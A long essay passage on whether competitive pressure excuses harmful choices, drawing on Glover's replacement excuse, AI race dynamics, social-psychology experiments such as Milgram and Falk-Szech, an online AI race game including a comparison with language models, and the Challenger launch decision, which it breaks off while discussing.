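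In his 1975 paper *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, the philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the excuse that someone else will do the harm anyway. His example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if nobody did such research, but correctly observes that someone else will do it if he doesn't. Glover pointed out that there is always somebody willing to be a contract killer or a police torturer. If the excuse works for the scientist, it is hard to find a wrong it wouldn't excuse.

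Glover dealt separately with the excuse that a single contribution is too small to matter. In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village at lunchtime, and each takes one villager's bowl of a hundred beans. A week later, feeling guilty, they return and each takes a single bean from every bowl. Nobody can notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit believes he has harmed no one, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concluded that we should divide such a harm among the people who cause it, so each bandit has done a hundredth of the damage. The same would apply to a hundred engineers who each reduce a safety margin by an imperceptible amount.

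That principle does not apply to the weapons scientist, since his replacement would do the whole job. Asking what would happen if every scientist took such work does not help either. An accurate description of his choice includes the equally qualified person who would replace him, and with that included, imagining that everyone acts the same way gives the same answer as before. If we leave other people's behaviour out of the description, the test can have terrible results, such as implying that a country should disarm alone because the world would be better if all countries disarmed.

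Glover thought it more promising to look at the other effects of taking the job. The scientist could have spent those years on something useful, whereas a rival candidate might not have chosen his work for its usefulness. Accepting the job makes the field slightly more respectable among colleagues who value the scientist's opinion. Refusing it on principle slightly weakens the field's standing, while a candidate who fails to get the job will just grumble about the lack of posts. Refusing also lets the scientist campaign against such research without looking like a hypocrite. Glover also considered the scientist who joins in order to work as slowly as he can without being fired, and warned that it is hard to keep constant pretence at work from spreading to the rest of one's life.

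These considerations don't always defeat the excuse. An obscure scientist with a large family and no prospect of other work might have few colleagues to influence and no useful research to go to. The excuse may hold for him, at least if only consequences matter. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of teaching notes on the paper, points out that someone who cares about fairness may deny that only consequences matter, and think it wrong to shirk one's part even when nobody else has to work harder.

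Some people refuse to take part in wrongdoing without claiming that their refusal will change anything. Glover calls this the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the novelist's remark that lies may come into the world, but not through him. Glover is wary of it, because other people may suffer so that one person can avoid doing wrong. In a case he takes from Bernard Williams, soldiers are about to shoot twenty prisoners, and a traveller can save nineteen of them by shooting one himself. But Glover also observes that Solzhenitsyn's own defiance had effects in Russia that no one could have calculated, and that they were well worth the risk.

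### When everyone uses the same excuse

Some side effects reinforce themselves. When fewer people buy a currency, confidence in it falls and even fewer buy it. Glover calls this a spiral, and notes that people can rarely tell where one will start or how fast it will move. Entry into a race can spiral in the same way.

Five laboratories could all prefer that nobody build a certain machine and still all start building it, because each expects another to start and trusts itself to be more careful. Each would be right that another would start. But at most one can be right that it is the most careful, and the belief that "someone worse" will build the machine must be false for at least the least careful laboratory. Kagan (2011) describes the general pattern, in which enough people acting the same way produce a bad result, although no individual seems to affect it.

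A structuralist can answer that each laboratory judged its situation correctly, since the others really were going ahead. That was true once they had started, but the same reasoning had helped make them start. In Time magazine in 2023, the AI researcher Katja Grace compared this trap to a crowd standing on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by walking carefully. One person thinks that sprinting might break the ice, but that he would sprint more carefully than Bob, who might go at any moment.

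### Whether structures leave room for choice

If a race is one of several equilibria, as in some of the models, incentives alone can't explain why it happened. People must also have expected a race rather than restraint, perhaps because of a rumour, a habit or one person's public promise. Structuralists reply that hardly anyone can change what everybody else expects. That is a fair point about a junior engineer, but it is less convincing about the head of a leading company, whose plans all the others watch.

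Sociologists have a more basic dispute about what structures are. Anthony Giddens argued in *The Constitution of Society* (1984) that they exist only in what people do. English grammar, for example, constrains speakers but survives only because people keep speaking English. On this view, a race consists of the racers' own decisions, so they can't blame it as if it were outside their control. Margaret Archer objected in *Realist Social Theory* (1995) that people often have to live with structures that others made.

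One of her illustrations is a campaign to teach a whole country to read. Suppose each literate person can teach one other person a year. If one in four can read at the start, the campaign takes two years, but if only one in sixteen can, it takes four. The teachers did not choose the initial literacy rate, which determines how long they must work, but their work eventually makes everyone literate. The order of events also matters in a race between companies. The founder of the first company is guessing when he says that somebody else will build the machine anyway, but the founder of the tenth can see that this is true because nine others are already building it.

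The two kinds of explanation may be compatible. The philosophers Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit offered a way to combine them in *Program Explanation* (1990). Suppose a sealed flask of boiling water cracks. One molecule caused the crack by striking the glass at its weak point, but the temperature made it almost certain that some molecule would. Jackson and Pettit say that the temperature "programs for" the crack. Similarly, an accident report may name the manager who signed the release, and the company's deadlines may still explain why some manager was going to sign one.

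This gives the structuralist an answer to the complaint that only people make decisions. But the temperature explains the crack only if nearly any arrangement of molecules at that temperature would have produced one. Similarly, if a different manager would probably have held the release back, the deadlines explain very little. Managers, unlike molecules, can also act together to change the deadlines they work under.

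Once a technology exists, the path to it also tends to look inevitable, and the alternatives that nobody pursued leave few records. Dotson (2015) discusses the social processes that lead people to believe a technology is obligatory or unavoidable, a belief that can discourage them from trying to govern it. But structuralists have evidence that doesn't depend on hindsight. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. The list is good evidence that individual inventors are replaceable, but weaker evidence that the inventions were bound to appear when they did, because it leaves out everything that only one person, or nobody, thought of. It also doesn't show that people were bound to use the inventions as they did.

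### Races that begin as beliefs

Yudkowsky tells a story about investors who think successful founders have red hair. An early investor may find this silly, but a young company needs several rounds of funding, and if later investors won't back a blonde founder, the early investor's money is lost. The later investors may privately find it silly too, but they all go on funding redheads because each expects the others to.

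Technology races can begin in much the same way. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race is dangerous even when no race is under way, because it can make cooperation harder and encourage participants to cut corners. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that Americans were accepting as fact, on thin evidence, that China was racing to build superintelligence. The physicists who feared a German atomic bomb had made a similar mistake.

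Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, found that the American belief in a race with China was well established. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to be first to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that does most intellectual tasks at least as well as the most competent people. But as late as October 2026, they judged that China did not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and they feared that the United States might provoke the race it believed it was already in.

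A structuralist would ask why people wrongly believe they are in a race. Governments hide their most advanced military work, so their rivals have to guess, and guessing too low can be fatal. Some people also benefit from spreading talk of a race. As Grace noted in Time, it may not matter much to most people whether Meta beats Microsoft, but it can matter enormously to researchers and investors seeking fame and fortune. A false belief in a race can also become true once enough people act on it. If one country starts to race because it wrongly thinks the other has, the other soon has good reason to join in. The best chance to correct the mistake is therefore early on, when a few well-placed people can still ask what the evidence is.

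Even when everybody really is racing, they may be wrong to, as Grace argued in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026). If chess champions play ferociously in a hall where all the prizes are for checkers, they are making a mistake, and their behaviour doesn't turn the event into a chess tournament. Likewise, several cities may be racing to haul wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do the same. Whether this is wise depends on whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers, and a citizen can't learn that from watching other cities. In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that countries would often do better not to race.

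Grace's distinction matters because people use the race to justify imposing large risks on others and to dismiss any attempt at an agreement. Both arguments hold only if going fast really is the best move for the racers. If the racers are mistaken about that, it makes sense to argue with them.

The structuralist has two good replies. First, the person who opens the gate may not share the city's interests. A chief executive who will be rich and famous if the horse holds treasure, and no worse off than everyone else if it holds soldiers, may be making no mistake by his own lights. Second, one mistaken competitor can be enough to cause a disaster. Suppose ten cities each have a horse full of soldiers outside, and each city independently has a 10 percent chance of misjudging its own. The chance that at least one city takes its horse in is 65 percent. If the soldiers would then attack all ten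 cities, good judgement does not save the other nine. In this case, the number of independent deciders explains the disaster better than anyone's incentives do.

### What a structural claim has to predict

An explanation that fits any result explains little. If a company cuts its safety team, someone can blame competition, and if it doubles the team, someone can say the company was competing for customers who value safety. In *Living in an Inadequate World*, a chapter of his book, Yudkowsky warns that seeing the same thing everywhere is the same as being blind. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* notes that a category of risks in which structural causes are "especially important" would have vague boundaries.

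A sharper claim about the Uber crash would also predict what happens in other cases. If the pressures explain the disabled brake, then other self-driving teams with close rivals and an uncertain future should have made similar trade-offs, and the same Uber engineers would have left the brake on if their unit had been secure. If comparable teams kept their safeguards, the explanation lies more with the people at Uber. Testing the claim requires comparing pressured teams with comfortable ones, because if nine in ten pressured teams cut corners and eight in ten comfortable ones do too, pressure explains very little.

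A structural claim also needs a date and a definite outcome. "Somebody will build it eventually" is almost impossible to disprove, and it doesn't help a person decide whether to refuse. People can test a more specific claim, such as "If this laboratory stops, another will reach the same point within a year," when a laboratory does stop. Believers in individual agency should likewise be able to predict which leaders will hold out under pressure, instead of crediting good character whenever things have gone well.

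### Whether structure excuses anyone

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, remarked in a comment on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* that calling a harm "structural" suggests no specific person or organisation was in the wrong. By contrast, people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them.

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young rejected the choice between blaming individuals and blaming nobody. In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011) she described Sandy, a single mother who has to leave her flat because a developer is converting the building. Sandy needs a car to reach her job from the places she can afford, so she buys one. She then finds a suitable flat, but the landlord wants three months' rent in advance and she has spent the money on the car. She and her children face homelessness, although everyone she has dealt with has obeyed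 the law and most have treated her decently.

Young argued that the people whose ordinary actions keep such a system going share a responsibility to change it. It is a forward-looking duty to act with others, and does not imply guilt for what has already happened. Young thought the extent of each person's responsibility depended on how much power they have over the process, how much they benefit from it, how strong an interest they have in changing it, and how easily they can organise. On those criteria, the head of a self-driving car company has more responsibility than an engineer, and twenty engineers who can speak together have more than one who cannot. Young also held that someone who breaks the law or lies about a danger remains liable in the usual way.

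In the foreword to the book, published after Young's death, Martha Nussbaum argued that a duty to act in the future cannot stay free of blame forever, because the future arrives and some people turn out to have done nothing. An engineer may have been unable to keep the brake on alone, but if he still hasn't raised the matter with his colleagues a year later, the pressure he was under no longer fully excuses him.

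## Controlled experiments on conscience under pressure

Since the early 1960s, researchers have tested claims like "pressure left me no choice" by putting similar people under different amounts of pressure and counting how many act decently.

### Haste and authority

In *From Jerusalem to Jericho* (1973), the psychologists John Darley and Daniel Batson tested 40 students at Princeton Theological Seminary. Each student had to walk to a nearby building to give a short talk, and on the way passed a man working for the experimenters, who was slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning. Some students believed they had a few minutes to spare, others that they should go straight over, and others that they were already late. Five of the 8 students with time to spare helped the man, as did 10 of the 22 in the middle group and 1 of the 10 who were late.

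Of the students about to speak on the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveller stops to help an injured stranger, 53 percent helped, compared with 29 percent of those with another topic. Darley and Batson nevertheless concluded that the topic made no reliable difference. Anthony Greenwald replied in 1975 that the data were too limited to support that conclusion. They are also too limited to show exactly how much haste matters, since one more helper among the late students would have doubled their rate of helping.

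Darley and Batson doubted that the late students were callous, because someone was waiting for them and some arrived visibly upset. A 1978 follow-up by Batson and colleagues supported this view, finding that hurry reduced helping mainly among students who thought the experimenter badly needed them. These students had two obligations and too little time for both. An engineer faces the same conflict when he owes his team a launch but also owes it to the public to test the product first.

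In Stanley Milgram's *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963), an experimenter at Yale ordered each of 40 men to give another man an electric shock for every wrong answer, raising the voltage each time. The shocks were fake and the other man was an accomplice. Twenty-six of the 40 continued to the maximum of 450 volts. The men kept their $4.50 payment whatever they did, so refusing would have led to little more than an unpleasant scene.

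In a later version, two more accomplices sat beside the participant and helped to run the session. One refused to go on after 150 volts and the other after 210. Only 4 of 40 participants continued to 450 volts. People were much more willing to assist with the harm than to inflict it themselves. In another version, an accomplice pressed the switch while the participant did a lesser task, such as reading out the questions, and 37 of 40 stayed to the end.

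Later researchers have qualified these results. In *Meta-Milgram* (2014), Haslam, Loughnan and Perry combined 21 of Milgram's conditions, with 740 participants, and found that 43.6 percent obeyed to the end, well below the well-known figure of 65 percent. Perry and colleagues reported in *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (2020) that people who believed more firmly that the shocks were real were more likely to refuse, so some of the obedience came from people who suspected that nobody was being hurt.

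Jerry Burger repeated part of Milgram's procedure with 70 adults in *Replicating Milgram* (2009). For ethical reasons, he screened out people it might distress and stopped everyone at 150 volts, the point at which the victim first demands to be let out. In the comparable Milgram experiment, 33 of 40 people went past this point, and 26 of those 33 went to the end. In Burger's version of that experiment, 28 of 40 were ready to continue, so obedience had fallen little in 45 years, if at all.

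He also tested a single dissenter, who refused at 90 volts. Of the 30 people who saw this, 19 (63 percent) were still ready to continue, compared with 70 percent without a dissenter. With so few people, the true effect could be anything from a drop of almost 30 points to a modest rise. The test also differed from Milgram's, which used two dissenters who refused only after the victim had begun to protest in earnest.

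### A mouse, a donation and the thought that someone else will do it

In *Morals and Markets* (2013), the economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech offered people in Bonn €10 to let a healthy laboratory mouse be gassed. Participants first watched a video of such a death. Of 124 people who decided alone, 46.0 percent took the money. Others bargained in pairs over how to split €20, and the mouse died if they agreed on a price. Of 36 sellers in these pairs, 72.2 percent accepted €10 or less. In a larger market with several buyers and sellers, about 76 percent of sellers did. The laboratory would have killed all the mice as surplus anyway, so the experiment saved some, but participants learned this only afterwards.

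Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values. Luetge and Rusch (2013) objected in *The Systematic Place of Morals in Markets* that real markets operate under very different rules, and that the experiment did not show which alternative would do less damage. In their reply, Falk and Szech suggested that a market might weaken scruples by showing traders that others are trading, by letting two people share the guilt, and by letting each of them think that someone else would have made the deal.

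Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020) raised a more damaging objection in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* In Falk and Szech's experiment, people who decided alone did so once, while people in the market traded for ten rounds, and Falk and Szech counted the lowest price each seller accepted in any round. Bartling and colleagues therefore varied the market and the number of rounds separately. Their participants in Zurich could either take up to 20 Swiss francs for themselves or have the experimenters pay 60 francs for a leprosy patient's operation in India. The table shows how many were willing to give up the operation for 10 francs or less.

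| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| **Deciding alone** | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| **Bargaining in a market** | 41.8% | 74.5% |

Repetition greatly increased the share of people who gave in, while the market made almost no difference. Part of the increase comes from the method of counting, because the right-hand column includes anyone who gave in even once in ten rounds. If each person's typical price is used instead of their lowest, the share after ten rounds is about 57 percent both alone and in the market, still well above 41 percent. Most people who decided alone for ten rounds changed their price at least once, and they accounted for nearly all the extra lapses.

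Ignorance of the norm doesn't explain the lapses. Bartling and colleagues asked 62 other people how most people would judge someone who took 20 francs when doing so meant the operation would not happen, and 61 expected disapproval. Yet 62 percent of those who decided once, alone, would take some amount up to 20 francs. The result also suggests why it is harder to act well throughout a long career than in a single decision. Someone with a 5 percent chance of giving in on any one occasion has about a 40 percent chance of doing so at least once in ten, if the occasions are independent, and a single lapse is enough to cause some kinds of harm.

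Falk and Szech had named the replacement excuse as one possible cause, and they later tested it without a market, with Neuber, in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (2020). Each group of eight people decided the fate of eight mice. Each person privately chose whether to take €10, and if even one did, all eight mice died. In these groups, 58.6 percent took the money, compared with 46.0 percent of people who each decided about one mouse. Both mouse papers report the same result for 124 people deciding alone, so they probably share a control group.

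At least one person in every group took the money, so every mouse died. Fifty-three of the 128 people acted on their good intentions and turned down €10, but saved no mice because a group's mice survived only if all eight members refused. If people in groups had refused as often as people who decided alone, a group would still have saved its mice less than 1 percent of the time.

Falk and colleagues explain the extra killing by each person's belief about being decisive. Let *p* be the probability someone assigns to all seven others refusing. Refusing costs €10 and saves the mice only with probability *p*, so someone who cares only about results should refuse if the eight lives are worth more to them than

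€10 / *p*.

If *p* is 10 percent, the threshold is €100. Half the participants estimated *p* at 10 percent or less, and those with lower estimates were much more likely to take the money. Based on how people behaved, *p* was really about 0.2 percent, which would put the threshold near €4,800. So some people refused the money because they had too much faith in one another.

From these choices, Falk and colleagues estimated that only 8.9 percent would have let eight mice die for €10 if each had decided alone. This estimate is uncertain because it assumes that kind people are no more likely than others to expect kindness. Even among people certain that refusing would change nothing, 17.9 percent refused, in line with the Solzhenitsyn principle.

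A second experiment replaced the mice with a €15 donation to a charity for children with cancer, and the groups again behaved more selfishly. In a version where people chose in turn, hardly anyone refused the money after learning that someone before them had taken it.

### Forty-five experiments on one question

Disputes like the one over the market experiment raise the question of how much we can conclude from any single design. In *Competition and moral behavior*, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) asked research teams to design online experiments on whether competition affects moral behaviour, then ran 45 of the designs on 18,123 people. They randomly assigned each person to a design and to a version with or without competition.

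The designs varied widely. One experiment measured how much people lied when they were paid for each puzzle they reported solving, with a bonus in the competitive version for reporting more than a rival. In another, the fastest of 25 people at a dull task won £10, and everybody then decided how much of a separate 50 pence to give to charity. A third handed out symbolic medals and then let people raise or cut one another's earnings.

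On average, competition made behaviour slightly worse, by about 0.09 standard deviations. By a rough calculation that assumes bell-shaped scores, if one person were picked at random from each condition, the competitor would behave worse about 52 times in 100, compared with 50 if competition had no effect. There was no clear sign of harm in the half of the designs that other teams had rated more highly.

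The results varied between designs much more than chance would explain. Huber and colleagues estimate that the true effect has a standard deviation of 0.17 across designs, twice the size of the average effect. If the true effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in about three designs out of ten. An experimenter who ran only one design could therefore have reported with confidence either that competition worsens behaviour or that it improves it.

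This counts against any claim that rivalry by itself makes people behave badly. It is weaker evidence about races in which being cautious means falling behind. Bad behaviour improved a person's chance of winning in 26 of the 45 designs, but not in the other 19. Huber and colleagues found no clear difference between the two sets, but they had little statistical power to detect one. All the experiments were also online contests between strangers, with small sums at stake.

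### A race between two imaginary companies

In July 2026 Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han published *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, in which carelessness helped people win. They paired strangers online and told each to act for a company racing for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development without seeing the other's current choice. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe one and a half.

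Unsafe also paid more immediately. Players earned 1 unit each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. A race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so nobody knew which round would be the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

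The danger came at the end and threatened only a player who had won or tied. That player suffered a setback, losing everything earned in the race, with probability

*m* × *u* / *T*,

where *u* is the number of rounds in which the player chose Unsafe, *T* is the total number of rounds, and *m* is the maximum risk. Depending on the group, *m* was 10, 60 or 90 percent.

Suppose *m* is 60 percent and the race ends after nine rounds. Anna chooses Safe every time, while Ben chooses Unsafe three times. Anna takes 9 steps and Ben takes 10.5, so Ben wins. He earns 3 × 2.4 + 6 × 1 = 13.2 units, and the prize brings his total to 113.2. His chance of a setback is 60% × 3/9, or 20 percent, so he can expect about 91 units. Anna runs no risk and ends with 7.8. If Ben had also chosen Safe every time, they would have tied with 59 units each.

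The same arithmetic gives Ben's expected earnings for other choices, if Anna always chooses Safe.

| Ben's Unsafe choices in nine rounds | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| **1** | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| **3** | 109 | 91 | 79 |
| **9** | 109 | 49 | 12 |

Even at the highest maximum risk, Ben does best by choosing Unsafe once, because half a step is enough to win. As in the Oxford model of a race, he is tempted to cut just enough safety to pass a careful rival. But Anna can reason in the same way. If both choose Unsafe in every round, each can expect about 61 units at a maximum risk of 10 percent, 27 at 60 percent and 7 at 90 percent. Mutual caution would give each of them 59 units, which is far better at 60 and 90 percent but slightly worse at 10 percent, so choosing Unsafe at 10 percent is not imprudent.

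Domingos and Han recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished. From the second round onward, people chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time at both 60 and 90 percent. Before collecting the data, they had predicted that people would be more cautious at 90 percent than at 60 and that people's taste for gambling would matter, but neither prediction held.

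The 10 percent group behaved differently from the others, but that comparison is weak. Domingos and Han added the 10 percent group later, and 69 percent of it came from South Africa, compared with 23 percent of the 60 percent group. Once they allowed for nationality, age, sex and taste for gambling, the differences between the groups were no longer statistically significant.

They then searched the data for what did predict an Unsafe choice, and the best predictor was the opponent's last move. Seeing an opponent choose Unsafe multiplied the odds of choosing Unsafe in the next round by about 2.4, which would raise a 50 percent chance to about 70 percent. Starting with Unsafe also predicted later Unsafe choices, though less strongly.

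Being behind, which gave the paper its title, has the weakest support of the three. When both players had just chosen Safe, a player further ahead was less likely to switch to Unsafe, but this was statistically significant only when the analysis also counted first-round choices. When a player had just chosen Unsafe and their opponent Safe, the estimates were in the opposite direction. Domingos and Han acknowledge that these patterns came from an exploratory search and do not prove that one move caused the next.

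The experiment shows how players can abandon caution even if none of them likes risk. A player who answers each Unsafe move with another may only be trying not to lose. But matching moves could also lead players to caution, since a Safe move made a Safe reply more likely.

### A model of how careless habits spread

Domingos and Han also built an evolutionary model, in which players copy whatever seems to work. Each follows one of four rules: always Safe, always Unsafe, start Safe and then copy the opponent's last move, or start Unsafe and then copy. Now and then a player compares earnings with another, and adopts the other's rule with probability

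1 / (1 + e<sup>−β*d*</sup>),

where *d* is how much more the other rule earns and β is how strongly players respond to earnings. Occasionally a player tries a rule at random.

When players respond strongly, "always Unsafe" takes over at a maximum risk of 10 percent, "start Unsafe, then copy" at 60 percent, and "start Safe, then copy" at 90 percent. "Always Safe" never lasts, because a player who is careless once and then Safe beats it by half a step. "Start Safe, then copy" succeeds at 90 percent because a player using it against a reckless opponent stays half a step behind for the whole race and so never faces the setback. In a real race, falling behind would not protect a company from a disaster that harmed everyone.

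The version of the model in which players respond strongly to earnings fits people badly. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) report that it predicted 99, 98 and 2 percent Unsafe choices, while real players chose Unsafe 64, 56 and 56 percent of the time. Domingos and Han got a better fit by setting β, the strength of that response, to 0.01 and adding more random choices. At that setting, a player who sees another rule earning 50 units more adopts it only 62 percent of the time. At the original setting of 2, the player is practically certain to switch. The model therefore matches the data mostly by assuming that people respond weakly to earnings. It illustrates how competition could spread carelessness, but it is not good evidence that this happened among the participants.

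### Language models in the same race

In an August 2026 paper, Pham, Domingos and colleagues also had seven language models play the game, each against a copy of itself. In the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices ranged from 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 chose Unsafe 22 percent of the time, and its Claude Opus 5 did so 33 percent of the time. People chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time.

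Humans and models differed more in their sequences of moves than in their averages. Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences into eleven common patterns and found all eleven among the humans, but every sequence from Claude Opus 5 fit one of two. A single sentence describing a company's executive as cautious or fond of risk changed the models' share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, a measured taste for gambling predicted almost nothing about their choices.

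The low figures do not show that the models acted from conscience. When Pham and colleagues checked a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, it recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out how a move changed the race only 22 percent of the time. Its choices also changed when they replaced the words "Safe" and "Unsafe" with the letters P and Q. They did not report this check for the seven models in the main comparison. The study is useful mainly as a warning against using language models in place of people in research on races, because a model can match the human average without reproducing the range of human behaviour.

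### Who holds out, and what they see others do

The largest effects come from the smallest groups. In groups of 8 and 10 students, haste reduced the rate of helping by more than 50 percentage points, and two dissenters reduced obedience by a similar amount in groups of 40. The largest study, with 18,123 people, found an effect too small to notice in a single workplace. These experiments applied different pressures, so their results do not contradict one another. But the claim that situations easily overpower character rests mostly on the older, smaller studies.

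A sizeable minority resisted in nearly every case. Fourteen of Milgram's first 40 participants stopped, 41 percent of people in the mouse groups refused the money, and players in the AI race chose Safe about 42 percent of the time. The same people would not necessarily resist every time. In Zurich, 57 of the 98 people who decided alone for ten rounds changed their price, so a person could resist in one round and not in the next. An organisation that relies on a few people of firm character may find that they do not always resist.

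What people saw others do often mattered more than their own tendencies. Participants obeyed far less when two people beside them refused. In the charity experiment, generosity nearly disappeared after one earlier participant chose to take. In the race, an opponent's last move best predicted a player's next one. Solomon Asch had found something similar in the 1950s, when he asked students to match the lengths of lines after accomplices had given a wrong answer. *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955) reports that students went along with the group about 37 percent of the time. With one ally who answered correctly, they made only a quarter as many errors.

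Burger's result shows that one dissenter is not always enough. The ally in Asch's experiment only had to confirm what the student could already see, whereas stopping a harm may require everyone to refuse. The mouse groups had dozens of dissenters, but nobody could see them. If people had announced their refusals one at a time, each refusal would have raised the others' estimate of *p* and lowered the price of refusing. The mice would still have died in any group where one person was determined to take the money. Visible dissent can therefore achieve more where each refusal reduces the harm than where a single participant can cause all of it.

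### Stakes, careers and outsiders

It is hard to know whether people would give in more or less often if the stakes were larger than €10 or a £2 prize. A salary or a company's survival gives a person more reason to give in, but a human death gives more reason to refuse than a laboratory mouse's does. Because every participant could afford to refuse, the experiments provide little evidence about how much slack a person needs to refuse.

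Nobody in these experiments could be promoted, resign or hire a successor. Random assignment also rules out selection, which may be one of the main ways competition changes an industry, and an hour of play is too short for socialisation. Milgram's participants faced authority, but they had no career under the man giving the orders, no safety department or lawyer to consult, and no colleagues to see the next morning.

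The AI race also leaves out harm to other people. Its setback hurts only the winner, so choosing Unsafe is closer to gambling than to doing wrong. If the setback fell on strangers instead, two players who always chose Unsafe would each keep 68 units on average, compared with 59 if both always chose Safe, so a selfish pair would have no reason to be careful at any level of risk. Players who cared about the strangers would have a new reason for caution, but each would still know that one Unsafe move by the other could decide the race. Domingos and Han's data cannot show how many people would choose Safe under those conditions.

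## Organisations and their leaders: accident inquiries and statistical comparisons

The laboratory experiments left out customers, careers and chains of command. All three were present on the evening of 27 January 1986, the day before the space shuttle Challenger was due to launch from Florida.

### The evening before Challenger

The shuttle's booster rockets came in segments, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints between them against hot gas. Each joint had two rings, so that the second could hold if the first leaked. Morton Thiokol, a company in Utah, built the boosters for NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama. When Thiokol's engineers heard that the temperature would fall to about 22°F (−6°C) overnight, they feared that the rubber would be too stiff to seal the joints in time. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, compared using cold rubber to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a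 sponge.

At 8:45 p.m. Thiokol's engineers made their case by telephone to NASA managers in Alabama and Florida. They advised against launching with the rings below 53°F (12°C), their temperature on the coldest launch so far, which had also had the worst leak. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, presented the recommendation, and Joe Kilminster, who ran the booster programme, supported it. Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's booster manager, objected that with such a limit the shuttle might not fly until April. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled by the advice but would not launch against it.

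Thiokol's people asked for five minutes to talk privately and took thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued with sketches and photographs until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, the most senior manager present, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision without the engineers. At about 11 p.m. Kilminster told NASA that the data were inconclusive and that Thiokol now recommended launching. A NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody on the line spoke. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight the next morning, killing all seven people aboard.

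The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their position "to accommodate a major customer". It also criticised Marshall's managers for keeping problems to themselves. After serious O-ring damage in 1985, Marshall had placed a formal constraint on further launches, which Mulloy then waived for six flights in a row. The officials with final authority over the launch did not know about the constraint, the waivers or that evening's argument.

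Lund described to the Rogers Commission how the pressure worked. Thiokol had always had to show NASA that its boosters were ready to fly, but that evening he found himself trying to show that they would fail. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," he said. He realised only days later that the burden of proof had been reversed.

The engineers could also have made a better case. People at NASA pointed out that a booster launched at 75°F had leaked too, and Boisjoly admitted that he could not quantify his fear. But the data to do so existed. This table covers the 23 earlier flights whose boosters NASA had recovered, including those with no O-ring damage in these joints.

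| Temperature at launch | Flights with damage | Flights without damage |
|---|---|---|
| **Below 65°F** | 4 | 0 |
| **Above 65°F** | 3 | 16 |

If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four cold flights would be among the seven damaged ones would have been about 1 in 250. The engineers had only an afternoon to prepare, and nobody presented the figures this way. Part of the failure was therefore an ordinary mistake in handling evidence, made by people whose intentions remained good under pressure.

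### How the accepted risk grew

Journalists at the time portrayed managers as knowing that the Challenger launch was dangerous and breaking the safety rules to keep to the schedule. *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of the Marshall centre, describes a slightly milder official verdict, that managers knew or should have known that the joints were hazardous. The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years in the archives and reached a different conclusion in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She later summarised it in *System Effects, Failure, and Repair* (2024), writing that the managers followed the rules, and that the amount of damage the rules allowed had grown.

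The designers had expected no damage to the O-rings. When a shuttle came back with some in 1981, engineers studied it, made what they thought was a repair, and judged the joint safe to fly. Later damage was worse, but each time they compared it with what they had already accepted. Tests also supported them. In one series, they cut an eighth of an inch out of a ring and it still sealed, which suggested a margin of about three times the worst erosion seen in flight. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance, in which people repeatedly reinterpret a departure from the design as acceptable until it no longer looks like a departure.

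If reviewers accept damage 20 percent worse at each review than at the one before, the limit rises about sixfold over ten reviews, although nobody has ever approved an increase of more than 20 percent at once.

The two accounts differ on what the managers believed. In the popular version, the managers knowingly took a risk, which was an incentive effect. In Vaughan's account, the cause was closer to socialisation, since years of reviews had taught them that the joint was safe. Mulloy's testimony fits Vaughan's account. He said that no launch rule covered the temperature of the joint, that the matter belonged at his level, and that he still thought so after the accident. He had an obvious interest in saying this, but managers who believed the launch might kill the crew would have had little reason to think it would please anyone.

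Not everyone had been socialised in this way, however. Boisjoly had sent Lund a memo in the summer of 1985 warning that the joint could cause a disaster. Lund seems to have been an intermediate case. He agreed with the engineers at nine o'clock but had changed his mind by eleven, after hearing how unhappy his customer was and without seeing any new data.

### Who could have stopped the launch

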